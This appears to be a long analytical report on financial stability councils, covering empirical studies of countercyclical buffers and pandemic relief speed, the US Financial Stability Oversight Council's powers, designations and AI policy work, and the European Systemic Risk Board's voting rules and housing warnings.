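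The abstract of the final article, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Edge and Liang, 2022), keeps the draft's findings on strength and direct authority. It now defines strong councils by their tools and voting processes, and refers to countries "increasing" the buffer where the draft referred to using it. It no longer mentions the number of agencies, which the draft's abstract gave as a main result. That finding may still hold, but the estimates for the number of agencies are best treated as results of the 2020 draft.

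### Relaxing the rules in the pandemic

Brei and Gadanecz studied 100 relief measures that authorities in 56 countries took between January and October 2020. About a third released macroprudential buffers, which exist to protect the whole system, including the countercyclical buffer. The other two-thirds relaxed or adjusted microprudential rules, which concern individual institutions. These measures included waivers on capital and liquidity ratios, looser accounting standards, freezes on dividends and bans on short selling (betting that a share price will fall).

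In 2020, authorities used microprudential tools to protect the whole financial system. Using the tools this way can create a conflict between a supervisor's duty to each bank and the needs of the economy. A council might be most useful when such a conflict arises.

The main measure of time ran from a country's first pandemic restriction, such as a lockdown, to its first relief measure. For each later relief measure, it ran from the previous one. This is a reasonable approximation of decision delay, since a government that has imposed restrictions knows it has a problem.

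On average, microprudential measures took 56 days in countries with a council and 88 days in countries without one. After allowing for region, population density, income, hospital capacity and the strength of the government's wider response, Brei and Gadanecz estimated that countries with a council took their first such measure about 20 days sooner. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 12 days and a 95% range from 43 days sooner to three days later. Including later measures raises the estimate to 23 days and narrows the range to between 12 and 34 days.

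### Countries that had not acted

Some countries took no measure before the study ended on 21 October. In the calculations that produced the 20-day figure, Brei and Gadanecz counted these countries as if they had acted on that date. For example, if three countries act on days 30, 50 and 70, and a fourth has still not acted when a study stops on day 250, this method gives an average of 100 days, even though the fourth might act much later or never. Leaving out the fourth country, which is the slowest, would give an average of 50 days.

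As a check, they used survival analysis, which does not require inventing a date for the fourth country. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live, and here "survival" means that a country has not yet acted. The fourth country is entered as having waited at least 250 days. The method then estimates the hazard, the chance that a country still waiting will act at a given moment.

Brei and Gadanecz found that the hazard of a microprudential measure was 1.43 times as high in countries with a council, and that after 100 days the probability of having relaxed a microprudential rule was 44% with a council and 27% without.

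The higher hazard explains only about half of that gap. If 27% of countries without a council have acted, 73% are still waiting. Multiplying the hazard by 1.43 reduces that share to 0.73^1.43, or 64%, so about 36% would have acted. The rest of the gap, up to 44%, therefore seems to reflect other differences between the two groups of countries. Brei and Gadanecz also found no significant effect of councils on whether a country took any measure at all during the ten months.

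### Stronger powers, more members and central banks

The next table gives their estimates for first responses. The council rows compare each kind of council with no council, and the last row compares countries where the central bank supervises banks with those where it does not. An asterisk marks estimates that were not statistically significant at the 10% level.

| Arrangement | Microprudential measures | Macroprudential measures |
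| --- | --- | --- |
| Any council | 20 days faster | 15 days slower |
| Council with soft powers | 32 days faster | 15 days slower |
| Council with medium or hard powers | 12 days faster* | 15 days slower |
| Council with more members than the median | 34 days faster | 17 days slower |
| Council with fewer members than the median | 43 days slower | 4 days slower* |
| Central bank chairs the council | 13 days faster | 44 days slower |
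| Central bank supervises banks | 33 days faster | 35 days slower |

These estimates give little support to the claim in the article's abstract that links stronger powers to faster responses. For microprudential measures, councils that could only discuss and share information had the larger effect. Similarly, the survival analysis estimated a hazard ratio of 1.25 for medium or hard powers and 1.67 for soft powers, though only the first was precise enough to be statistically significant. The evidence that having a council helped is clearer than the evidence that giving it powers helped further.

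Where the central bank supervised banks or chaired the council, the first microprudential response came 13 to 33 days sooner, but macroprudential responses came much later. Brei and Gadanecz suggest that having analysis and implementation in one place saves time, but this does not explain the slower macroprudential responses.

The evidence is mixed on whether central banks act more readily than other authorities. A 2013 study by Lim and colleagues found that countries tightened policy faster in response to credit growth when the central bank was the sole macroprudential authority or chaired the council. The study covered 39 countries and their institutions as of 2011, before most of the new councils existed. Using later data, Edge and Liang found that central banks were no more likely than independent regulators to use the countercyclical buffer.

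### Buffers for the whole system

The pandemic study's findings on macroprudential measures appear to have changed between its two versions. The abstract of the working paper, *Inter-agency coordination bodies and the speed of prudential policy responses* (Brei and Gadanecz, 2021), reported that councils were associated with slower macroprudential responses. The abstract of the 2025 article omits this finding, and its introduction reports no robust evidence of faster responses.

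The change is mostly in emphasis, because the working paper's introduction already contained the weaker statement. In the 2025 article, the first macroprudential response still came about 15 days later in countries with a council. Those countries were about three days faster when later responses were included, and the survival analysis showed no significant difference. Brei and Gadanecz call this evidence mixed. They also found that these estimates changed more than the microprudential ones when they added or removed control variables.

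The speed at which countries release a buffer is also hard to compare because some have none to release. Edge and Liang's figures show that most countries still had their countercyclical buffer at zero in May 2019. Some could lower other buffers, but a council that had failed to tighten in the boom had fewer ways to loosen in the downturn. Such a council could look slow to respond in the 2020 data because of its failure to tighten years earlier.

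Most of the macroprudential releases also came from Europe, in March and April 2020. The European Central Bank was issuing recommendations to the euro area at the same time, and it reviewed national buffer decisions there. The timing of a national release may therefore reflect coordination between countries as much as coordination within one.

### Why the studies disagree about size

In Edge and Liang's draft, countries with large councils were less likely to raise the buffer. But Brei and Gadanecz found that a large council was associated with faster microprudential relief in the pandemic, and they take this as a sign that councils can coordinate many agencies efficiently.

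Larger councils may also have appeared faster because of how the study measured speed. It counted a first response as soon as any authority took a measure of the relevant kind, such as a bank supervisor waiving a capital ratio or a securities regulator banning short selling. In the delay model from the previous section, the first action comes sooner when more agencies can each act alone. If countries with large councils also tend to have many regulators, they had more agencies that could act first.

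Setting a countercyclical buffer, by contrast, involves one decision about one rate, and more members mean more positions to reconcile. In 2020, smaller councils took a simple average of 38 days on macroprudential measures and larger ones took 57, which is consistent with this explanation, although the figure for smaller councils comes from only six measures.

For microprudential measures, smaller councils averaged 65 days and larger ones averaged 54. Brei and Gadanecz write that small councils had a similar but weaker advantage here, which contradicts their own table. Their later estimates, like the table, show that larger councils were faster.

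Regulators also face different pressures in the two decisions. Inaction bias should delay raising the buffer much more than granting pandemic relief, because most of the relief helped banks and borrowers immediately, while any harm would come later through weaker banks. Freezing dividends was an exception because it obviously cost shareholders money, but the study combines it with measures that banks welcomed.

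The faster relief is evidence that councils helped agencies coordinate once nearly everyone agreed that they had to act. It is weaker evidence that councils overcame inaction bias, which is how Brei and Gadanecz interpret it. Edge and Liang came closer to studying whether a council can persuade reluctant agencies to impose costs in good times, and their results favour small councils with real powers.

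### Few countries, and councils they chose for themselves

Both studies have very small samples. Only 14 countries had used the countercyclical buffer by 2019. In the pandemic study, countries without a council accounted for nine macroprudential and 12 microprudential measures, and those 12 provide the comparison for the averages of 88 and 56 days. Small councils accounted for nine of the microprudential measures. The estimated 77-day difference between small and large councils is longer than the average response time of 62 days, so it more likely reflects a few unusual countries than the true effect of an extra member or two.

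Brei and Gadanecz had 56 observations for each set of first responses and about ten characteristics to account for. They calculated the uncertainty by grouping countries into a handful of regions, a method that can be unreliable with so few groups. They also tried to re-estimate the results on 100,000 random samples, but only about a tenth of these runs completed. Some estimates may therefore be less precise than they appear.

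Governments also choose whether to have a council and what powers to give it. Countries with a single authority tend to be smaller, and a country that suffered badly in 2008 may both create a strong council and want higher buffers. Edge and Liang controlled for the cost of the crisis, and the effect of council strength on buffer use remained. They also estimated council strength and buffer use jointly, but none of the country characteristics they included significantly predicted strength, so this may have done little to remove the bias from governments choosing their own councils.

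The strongest and weakest councils both occur in countries with high incomes, developed financial sectors and a fairly strong rule of law, so wealth alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

Brei and Gadanecz concluded that unmeasured differences between countries would need to be more than seven times as important as the measured factors to reduce the microprudential effect to zero. Their test assumes that a complete set of factors could explain 1.3 times as much of the variation in first response times as the measured factors did, or about 18% compared with 14%. If a complete set could explain much more than 18%, the result is less secure.

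Some councils may be token gestures, which the political scientists Lombardi and Moschella call symbolic delegation. Edge and Liang compared this theory with functional delegation, in which politicians hand a technical task to experts. If delegation is functional, politicians should give the council powers, and its existence should change policy. Edge and Liang concluded that the symbolic theory fits most councils better, except the strongest and smallest.

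If some councils are token bodies, comparing all countries that have a council with all those that do not will understate what a well-designed council can do, because the token councils lower the average. It also becomes harder to interpret the fast pandemic responses of councils with soft powers. Talking may have been enough in an emergency, or the agencies in those countries may already have worked well together and would have acted just as fast without a council.

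### Fast decisions and good ones

Neither study shows that countries with more active councils made better decisions. Edge and Liang say they do not judge whether raising the buffer was right. Brei and Gadanecz measured how soon relief came, but a fast waiver could have left a weak bank with too little capital. Some relief may also have missed its target. At a Columbia SIPA conference on bank regulation, Aniruddha Rajan of the Bank of England presented a study finding that British banks used part of the pandemic release to add to their own capital surpluses.

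Since then, regulators have developed a way to rely less on quick decisions during a boom. The Basel Committee's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* (2022) discusses keeping the buffer above zero even when risks are normal, and notes that the pandemic and recent geopolitical shocks were unpredictable. Britain's Financial Policy Committee (2022) had already raised its rate in steps from zero in December 2021 to a "neutral" 2% in July 2022. Under this policy, members do not have to agree that a boom is under way before banks build up capital. As a result, a rate above zero, which Edge and Liang used as their sign of action, no longer shows that regulators responded to a growing risk.

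Where the buffer does depend on recognising a boom, outsiders have no reliable test of whether a council has waited too long. Basel guidance recommends looking at the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far the ratio of credit to GDP is above its long-run trend, and suggests acting when the gap reaches two percentage points. But Edge and Liang found that the gap did not predict use of the buffer. It averaged −7.9 percentage points in the countries and years in which the buffer was in use, lower than the −6.3 average in the rest. A council can therefore have good reasons to ignore the gap, which a merely reluctant council could also cite to justify a delay.

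The recommendations in the Brookings summary would make it easier to tell these cases apart. Edge and Liang want every member agency to have its own responsibility for financial stability as well as the shared one. They also want each agency that controls a tool to describe in advance the conditions under which it would use that tool. A parliament could then compare the agency's conduct with its earlier statement, even if the council had reached no decision.

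## The United States Financial Stability Oversight Council

Most of the councils in those two studies had no binding powers, but the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can put a financial firm under Federal Reserve supervision by its own vote. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 21 July 2010, after a crisis that had spread partly through firms without bank-style regulation, such as the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG. The council later used this power on four firms, none of which was still under that supervision by the end of 2018.

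### Members and powers

The council has ten voting members. The Treasury Secretary is the chair. Eight others head the federal agencies that regulate banks, credit unions, securities, derivatives, housing finance and consumer finance, and the tenth is an insurance expert whom the president appoints. The five nonvoting members are three state regulators, one each for insurance, banking and securities, and the directors of two Treasury offices. One of those offices, the Office of Financial Research, collects data and studies risk for the council.

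Several of these agencies make decisions by a majority vote of a commission or board. On the council, however, the agency's head alone decides how to vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). The other commissioners have no right to attend council meetings, and in 2014 some at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reportedly complained about their lack of access. An agency head can therefore support a measure on the council that the agency itself would reject.

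The council cannot write rules for firms or markets. When it finds a threat in a member's area, it normally has to ask that member to act. Under Section 120 of the Act, it can recommend stricter rules to an agency after consulting the public. The agency must then adopt them, adopt something similar that the council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. If no agency has the necessary power, the council can ask Congress for a new law, but Congress has not acted on any of its requests.

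| Power | Effect | Use up to November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designate a non-bank financial firm | The Federal Reserve supervises the firm under stricter standards | Four firms, the last released in 2018 |
| Designate a payment, clearing or settlement system | Its existing regulator applies stricter risk-management rules | Eight systems, all since 2012 |
| Recommend rules to a member agency under Section 120 | Act or explain | Once, for money market funds |
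| Recommend how to settle a dispute over jurisdiction | Not binding | Never |
| Suspend or set aside a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Binding | Never |

### How the council designates a firm

The legal test is whether a firm's financial distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. Under its 2012 procedures, the council first screened a broad group of firms using six simple measures. It then consulted the remaining firms' regulators and examined those firms more closely. It asked the firms themselves for information only after this closer examination.

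If the council proposes to designate a firm, the firm can argue its case at a hearing before the final vote. A designated firm has 30 days to sue, and the court may decide only whether the designation was "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the council failed to reason properly from the evidence. The Federal Reserve writes and enforces the stricter standards for designated firms. The council must reconsider each designation at least once a year.

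To designate a firm, the council needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair, according to its proposed guidance in the Federal Register (2026). It needs the same vote to release a firm. When all ten voting seats are filled, two-thirds means seven votes, so the chair alone or any four members can block a designation.

If each member independently favours a proposal with probability 0.7, at least seven of the ten will favour it about 65% of the time. If the chair must be among them, the chance drops to about 51%, which is the 70% chance that the chair agrees multiplied by the 73% chance that at least six of the other nine do.

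Vacancies can raise or lower these odds. With nine members serving, the council needs only six votes, and the chance rises to 56%. With eight, it still needs six, and the chance falls to 45%. A serving member's absence does not lower the threshold, so it has the same effect as a vote against.

The chair's veto also adds time. In the delay model used earlier, seven of ten members become ready to agree after 1.10T on average, where T is the average time that one member needs. If the chair must be one of those who agree, the average rises to 1.40T. In three cases out of ten, the chair is among the last three members to be ready, and the council then waits another T on average for the chair.

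Real members are unlikely to vote independently, since the president chooses both the Treasury Secretary and the agency heads. If every member followed the chair, the proposal would pass 70% of the time with or without the veto. The veto matters most early in a presidency, when some agency heads may still be the previous president's choices.

### The four firms

The Congressional Research Service gives the following dates. The months are rounded.

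| Firm | Designated | Months since the Act | Released | Months designated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIG | 9 July 2013 | 36 | 29 September 2017, by the council | 51 |
| GE Capital | 9 July 2013 | 36 | 29 June 2016, by the council | 36 |
| Prudential | 20 September 2013 | 38 | 17 October 2018, by the council | 61 |
| MetLife | 19 December 2014 | 53 | 30 March 2016, by a court | 15 |

The council issued its final rule on designation procedures on 11 April 2012, almost 21 months after the Act, and made its first designations, of AIG and GE Capital, 15 months later. More than half of the wait therefore came before the council could consider any firm under those procedures. The voting rule on designations can account for only part of the last 15 months.

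The council's record with payment and clearing systems also suggests that the voting rule was not the main obstacle. Designating one of these systems requires the same two-thirds vote, and the chair has the same veto, yet the council designated eight in 2012 and has not changed the list since. The Congressional Research Service says these designations caused little controversy because the systems kept their existing regulators and faced rules much like those they already followed. The systems also gained access to Federal Reserve accounts and lending. The insurers, by contrast, gained a new federal supervisor in an industry that Congress had left to the states to regulate.

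Designation was also supposed to bring special requirements, which the Federal Reserve proposed but never completed, partly because it struggled to adapt bank rules to insurers. AIG therefore spent more than four years as a designated firm without having to meet them. If decision delay is measured until a binding decision sets a firm's obligations, the delay in these cases never ended.

The threat of stricter rules may still have changed how some firms behaved. Before the council released it from designation, GE Capital sold $272 billion of assets, cut its short-term funding by 86% and reorganised its corporate structure. Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury Secretary, argued in 2019 that designation had encouraged all the firms to reduce their risks. The evidence for Prudential is much weaker, since its total assets were larger at release than at designation. The council published a 66-page explanation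 of its decision to release Prudential, but blacked out so much of the evidence that outsiders could not properly judge the decision.

### MetLife's lawsuit

MetLife challenged its designation in a federal district court, which ruled that the council had acted arbitrarily and capriciously. The government appealed, but the first Trump administration dropped the appeal, so no appeals court decided whether the ruling was right. An analysis in the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) links the court's opinion to two conditions the council now proposes to adopt. Before designating a firm, the council would weigh the costs against the benefits and assess how likely the firm is to get into serious financial distress.

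The second condition can determine whether the first is met. Suppose a firm's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and supervision would cost $1 billion over ten years and halve the chance of failure. If that chance is 2% without supervision, the expected benefit of supervision is $5 billion, well above its cost. If the chance is 0.2%, the expected benefit is $0.5 billion and the council cannot designate the firm. Large financial firms fail so rarely that nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 0.2% one, and a firm that opposes designation will argue for the lower figure.

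Supporters of such a test see it as protection against an overbroad power. At a 2015 congressional hearing summarised in *Rethinking the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Saguato, 2022), Hal Scott asked for more transparency and a cost-benefit analysis. Robert Hockett replied that the existing process was already consistent with ordinary administrative law. Another witness, Jonathan Macey, pointed out that the council can err either by missing a systemically important firm or by designating one that is not.

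A court can correct only the second of these errors, because the Act gives a designated firm the right to sue but gives no similar right to people who would suffer if the council wrongly left a firm alone. Under the 2012 procedures, the council also kept the names of the firms it was considering secret until it made a final decision, so outsiders could not tell which firms it had examined and dropped. The lawsuit did make the council answer to a court that could overturn its decision. But the council can avoid such scrutiny by designating no firms, which adds to its bias toward inaction.

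### Guidance that changes with the administration

The council sets much of the designation process in its own guidance. It replaced its 2012 guidance in December 2019, under the Trump administration, and replaced that version in November 2023, under the Biden administration. In September 2025, under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the council announced another review. On 25 March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose a return to most of the 2019 approach, as the U.S. Treasury reported.

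| Before designating a firm, must the council … | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| try to deal with the risk by regulating the activity? | Yes | No | Yes |
| weigh costs against benefits? | Yes | No | Yes |
| assess how likely the firm is to get into distress? | Yes | No | Yes |

The 2026 proposal would also restore the 2019 definition of a threat to financial stability as one that could inflict "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy". The 2023 definition required only that a threat could substantially impair the financial system's ability to support economic activity.

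Regulating an activity means setting rules for every firm that engages in a practice, such as a type of lending, rather than singling out a few companies. The council cannot impose such rules itself, so this approach makes it try its non-binding powers before its binding one. The Congressional Research Service found that agencies had adopted almost no rules of this kind since 2019. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), a law firm's briefing, concludes that the proposal would lengthen and narrow the path to designation.

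Two of its additions could make responsibility clearer. In some cases the council would write to the agency responsible for a risk and ask it to reply in writing, by a set date, with what it proposes to do. Before designating a firm, the council would also identify steps that the firm or its regulators could take to remove the threat. If the council published the letters and replies, Congress could see which agency had received a warning and how it had responded.

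Another change would have the council consider whether financial regulation itself places undue burdens on economic growth and so poses a risk to stability. The council could then list a safety rule as a threat.

The proposal was open for comment until 14 May 2026. At the council's July meeting, members heard a summary of the comments and were still working towards a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports votes on the budget and earlier minutes at the next meeting, on 29 September, but mentions none on the guidance. A House bill, H.R. 3682, would go further by making it a legal requirement for the council to consider other measures before designating a firm, so that a later administration could not drop the requirement by rewriting the guidance.

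These revisions all concern the council's power to designate firms, but the public record shows no attempt to use that power since 2014. The council designated no firms even under the more permissive 2023 guidance, so the guidance alone cannot explain its inactivity.

### Money market funds and a reluctant commission

A money market fund invests in very short-term debt and traditionally lets investors buy and sell its shares at a fixed price of $1. If a fund has 100 investors with one share each but its assets are worth only $99.60, the first 50 to leave can still take out $50. The other 50 are left with $49.60, or just over 99 cents a share. Investors therefore have a reason to get out early, and many did in the 2008 crisis.

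In 2012 the SEC's chair wanted to reform money market funds, but a majority of the commissioners would not vote for it. The council, reportedly at her request, began the Section 120 procedure and published proposed recommendations on 13 November 2012. The SEC adopted reforms 20 months later, in July 2014. The council never issued a final recommendation, so the SEC was never required to act within 90 days or explain why it had not.

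This is the only time the council has used the procedure, and the best evidence that it can move a reluctant member agency. But the SEC's representative already agreed with the council, which helped her put pressure on her colleagues, who had no seats on it. The SEC also had a new chair by 2014, so the council's intervention may not have been what changed the outcome.

The council was less successful when the SEC opposed it. It considered designating asset managers, the firms that invest other people's money, but resistance from the industry and the SEC reportedly stopped the idea at an early stage. The council asked for public comments on the risks of asset management in December 2014, but it has never designated an asset manager. Both accounts rely partly on press reports, but they suggest that the council can strengthen an ally within an agency more easily than it can overcome an agency's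 opposition.

The SEC remained clearly accountable for the reforms it adopted because it had to vote on them, publish them and defend them as its own. Accountability would have been less clear if the council had imposed them.

### Political cycles and a cumbersome membership

Saguato argues that the council's main weakness is its dependence on elections. Because the Treasury Secretary sets the agenda, the council's activity varies with the administration. Its research office's budget shrank under Mnuchin, then roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024. The council's position on climate change has also reversed twice. Mnuchin reportedly considered it outside the council's remit, his successor Janet Yellen made it a priority and set up two committees, and Bessent's council disbanded both in September 2025.

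Saguato proposes that the Federal Reserve chair lead the council jointly with the Treasury Secretary, or that Congress create a new council on systemic risk within the Federal Reserve. Joint leadership could provide continuity but might add a veto. If both leaders had to consent in the earlier example, the chance of reaching seven votes would fall from 51% to 39%. It would also be harder to tell which leader had kept a measure off the agenda. Saguato considers that Congress may have wanted the council to change with elections. An advantage of the present arrangement is that Congress knows whom to question about the council's priorities.

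The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised American financial regulation as complex and fragmented in a 2016 report that Saguato cites. It also asked Congress to consider whether the council's powers matched its mission. A new chair would do little about these structural problems, because the council would still have to rely on other agencies to regulate most activities.

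The Congressional Research Service suggests that a 15-person body may be too cumbersome for making policy. Since 2020, smaller groups of the council's members have worked outside it on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value), trouble in the market for government debt, and, again, money market funds. This is consistent with the finding in Edge and Liang's draft that large councils were less likely to act. But an informal group, unlike the council, does not have to give Congress an annual report and testimony.

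Congress has not made full use of the Council's duties to report to it. The Treasury Secretary is supposed to testify every year, but the committees have not always scheduled the hearing. Each voting member must also state every year that the government and industry are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability, or say what more they should do. This is close to Bovens's method of judging members by their own contributions, but members have rarely dissented in public.

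The council's annual report is hundreds of pages long and repeats many of the same warnings. The 2022 edition mentioned the risk of rising interest rates in a box on page 38, and regulators took no public action before several large banks failed the following spring. According to the Congressional Research Service, one could see such a report as a way for officials to protect themselves from blame, since a list of every possible threat prioritizes none of them.

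### The case for weak powers

Some of this slowness protects firms. Designation imposes costs on a company that its competitors do not bear, and the four designated firms could credibly argue that the council had singled them out. A hearing, a high voting threshold and a right to sue reduce the risk of an arbitrary decision. The Federal Reserve's failure to write suitable standards for insurers suggests that quicker action could have left them with rules designed for banks.

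Another defence of the council's inability to overrule its members is that it protects the agencies' independence. Congress designed most financial regulators to have some distance from the president, while the Treasury Secretary carries out the president's economic policy. A council that could overrule its members would give the Secretary a way to control them. The Congressional Research Service adds that coordination helps only if the Secretary chooses the right policy. If the choice is wrong, agencies that think differently may notice.

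The council's history of consensus has three possible explanations. Members may have coordinated well, as Congress intended. The Treasury may have gained influence over agencies that were supposed to be independent. Or members may agree because one president has chosen most of them, in which case the council itself makes little difference.

The Congressional Research Service notes that President Trump and a majority of the Supreme Court have criticized the idea of independent agencies. If a president can direct the regulators anyway, keeping the council weak does less to protect their independence, and slow decisions are still a problem.

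The council's defenders can also point out that it is cheap, with 36 staff and a budget of $11 million in 2024. Brei and Gadanecz's pandemic results suggest that even a council with few powers can help in an emergency.

### Artificial intelligence in finance

The council first named AI as a risk in its December 2023 annual report (Insurance Journal, 2023). It warned of cyber risks and errors in the models banks rely on, and called on firms and regulators to be vigilant. In June 2024, the council held a conference on AI, where Treasury Secretary Janet L. Yellen spoke (Yellen, 2024).

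Under Bessent, the council has put more emphasis on adopting AI. The minutes of its 11 December 2025 meeting list an AI working group among its four main areas of work (FSOC, 2025). At that meeting, Bessent announced the AI Innovation Series, a set of discussions among financial firms, technology companies and regulators. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the council, told Banking Exchange that adopting AI was "critical to America's financial stability", because firms without it would be worse at detecting fraud and allocating credit.

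The series had four roundtables between March and May 2026. At the last one, participants asked regulators to help smaller institutions get access to AI and to start a discussion about who is liable when AI agents make purchases, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). The Treasury planned to use the discussions to develop policy recommendations on barriers to innovation and to help the working group promote the benefits of AI while monitoring its risks. The readouts of the council's July and September meetings mention no formal recommendation to a member agency on AI.

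Market participants have meanwhile grown more concerned about AI. In *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, a November article for Reuters, Schroeder (2026) reported that 87% of contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. Their worries included cyberattacks, complicated financing arrangements and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint.

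The council's strongest power, designating financial firms and payment systems, would be of limited use against such risks because an AI developer that supplies the same model to hundreds of banks is normally neither. The council could recommend that bank regulators set rules for using such a model, but it would depend on each regulator to act.

Congress is considering whether to give the council more specific duties. Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced S. 5358, the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), on 6 August, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee. According to a summary in PolicyRisk's *FAIRR Act*, the council would have to consult firms and their suppliers and report within 180 days on threats from AI, including market manipulation and autonomous agents. The two senators introduced a bill with the same title in December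 2023. According to the Augusta Free Press, it would have required the council to coordinate regulators' response to AI threats, find gaps in existing rules and carry out specific recommendations to close them.

The *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), a separate U.S. Senate bill from Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, would direct the Office of Financial Research to compel disclosure of data on how companies finance AI development. S. 5358 would have the same office study how financial firms use AI. The office has had no permanent director since 2022, and the Treasury's plans for 2026 would have cut its staff from 196 to 72.

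## The European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) can't order any firm or authority to do anything, and it has nearly four times as many voting members as the American council. Yet it had issued 30 recommendations on its own initiative by the end of 2024, according to the ESRB's review *Building on a decade of success* (2024), whereas the American council has used its act-or-explain power once. The review is the most detailed official assessment of the ESRB, but its four authors were all insiders: the first vice-chair, the chair of the technical committee, a vice-chair of the scientific committee and the vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB).

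### Who votes, and how many votes it takes

The General Board takes the ESRB's decisions. Under the amended European Union regulation, 37 people have a vote.

| Voting members | Votes |
| --- | --- |
| Central bank governors, one per member state | 27 |
| President and vice-president of the ECB | 2 |
| Chairs of the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities | 3 |
| Chair and two vice-chairs of the scientific committee | 3 |
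| Chair of the technical committee | 1 |
| European Commission | 1 |

The regulation also lists 30 members without a vote. Each member state sends one, usually from a financial supervisor. The other three are the head of the ECB's banking supervision, the head of the EU body that deals with failing banks, and the president of a committee that advises EU finance ministers. Authorities from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway also take part. The ESRB counts 78 member institutions in all.

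Some member states may send another authority in place of the central bank governor. If none does, central banks hold 29 of the 37 votes, enough to pass any measure on their own. Nobody with a post in a national government may be a member, whereas most national councils include the finance ministry. The president of the ECB chairs the ESRB, while the Treasury Secretary chairs the American council.

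The General Board can issue a confidential warning by a simple majority of the voting members present, and the chair breaks ties. It needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation, or to publish a warning or recommendation. The quorum is two-thirds of the voting members. If too few attend, the chair can call an extraordinary meeting with a quorum of one-third, but that meeting cannot decide to publish anything unless two-thirds are present.

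| Voting members present | Votes for a confidential warning | Votes for a recommendation, if nobody abstains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 37 (all) | 19 | 25 |
| 25 (normal quorum) | 13 | 17 |
| 13 (reduced quorum) | 7 | 9 |

Abstentions count against a confidential warning but not against a recommendation, because the rule for warnings counts the members present and the rule for recommendations counts the votes cast. With all 37 members present, a split of 16 for, 8 against and 13 abstaining would carry a recommendation but defeat a confidential warning, although a warning is the milder step.

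The General Board generally decides by consensus, so it rarely applies these thresholds. In the delay model used earlier, 37 members need 4.20T to reach unanimity and 1.10T to reach two-thirds. The extra delay from consensus is probably smaller in practice, because a member who holds out knows that the others can call a vote.

### Before the vote

The General Board must meet at least four times a year, and most of the work happens between meetings. Each quarter the secretariat drafts an update of the previous risk assessment. A working group on analysis and another on policy tools discuss the draft before it goes to the Advisory Technical Committee. This committee, which has more than 60 representatives from central banks, national supervisors and EU bodies, considers risks from a policy point of view. The ECB contributes its own surveillance note and presentations.

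The Advisory Scientific Committee, which consists of 15 outside experts and the chair of the technical committee, does research and gives advice. It has no regular part in the quarterly assessment, although its chair attends the technical committee's meetings. Finally, a 14-member Steering Committee reviews the documents and prepares the General Board's meeting.

These stages give every authority a chance to object before the vote. They also help explain why the assessments change so little. The ESRB found few material changes in its colour-coded risk ratings over the 28 quarters from early 2018 to mid-2024. It attributed this partly to the slow pace of change in finance and partly to members' fear of missing a risk that later materialises. It also warned that the desire for consensus can limit an assessment to what every member will accept.

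Slow access to data also delays the ESRB. It must justify each request it makes to the EU's supervisory authorities for data on individual firms. The authorities have always supplied the data in the end, but during the market turmoil of March 2020 and March 2023 the ESRB could not see banks' and insurers' balance sheets in time to analyse how their risks interacted.

### The property warnings of 2016

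The best-documented use of the ESRB's powers concerns housing. Its *Report on residential real estate and financial stability in the EU* (2015) examined how housing markets had caused financial trouble in the past. In 2016 the ESRB and the ECB screened all 28 member states using the same indicators and chose 11 for closer study. For each country, they looked at property prices, household debt and the possible effect on banks, then assessed whether national policies or institutions would reduce the danger.

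The ESRB issued warnings to eight countries: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It said it did not warn the other three because it found no significant medium-term risk in Malta and expected existing policies or institutions to contain the risks in Estonia and Slovakia.

The ESRB was looking about five years ahead and saw no direct near-term threat to banks, so these were early warnings, which inaction bias makes difficult to issue. A warning only draws attention to a risk, while a recommendation also specifies what to do and by when.

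| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| December 2015 | Report on housing and financial stability |
| 22 September 2016 | General Board adopts eight warnings |
| 28 November 2016 | Warnings published |
| 27 June 2019 | General Board adopts recommendations to six of the eight countries |
| 23 September 2019 | Recommendations published, with a follow-up report |
| 31 October 2021 | Dutch central bank reports on its response |
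| February 2022 | New assessment finds risks still high in four of the six countries |

In 2016 the General Board acted quickly, adopting the warnings about a week after the mid-September cutoff for the data used in the analysis. According to the ESRB, it decided that day to publish them, but they were published 67 days later. In 2019 the gap was 88 days. Part of the delay has a legal purpose, because the ESRB must tell the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, early enough for it to react, and must also notify the countries concerned. Those countries heard much sooner than the public. A confidential letter of 10 July informed the Dutch finance minister of the ESRB's *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2019).

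The longest interval by far was the 33 months between the warnings and the recommendations. The countries took steps during that time. Finansinspektionen's *ESRB recommendation to Sweden for vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sector* (2019), a notice from the Swedish supervisor, reported that the ESRB considered Sweden's measures since 2016 appropriate but still recommended action. Luxembourg's authorities needed a legal framework to limit how much people could borrow against their income or the value of a home, and Delano's *Lux faces medium term vulnerabilities real estate sector* noted in 2019 that lawmakers had not yet adopted the proposed framework. Decision delay in Luxembourg had therefore reached three years for these limits, and changing the ESRB's voting rule would not have shortened it.

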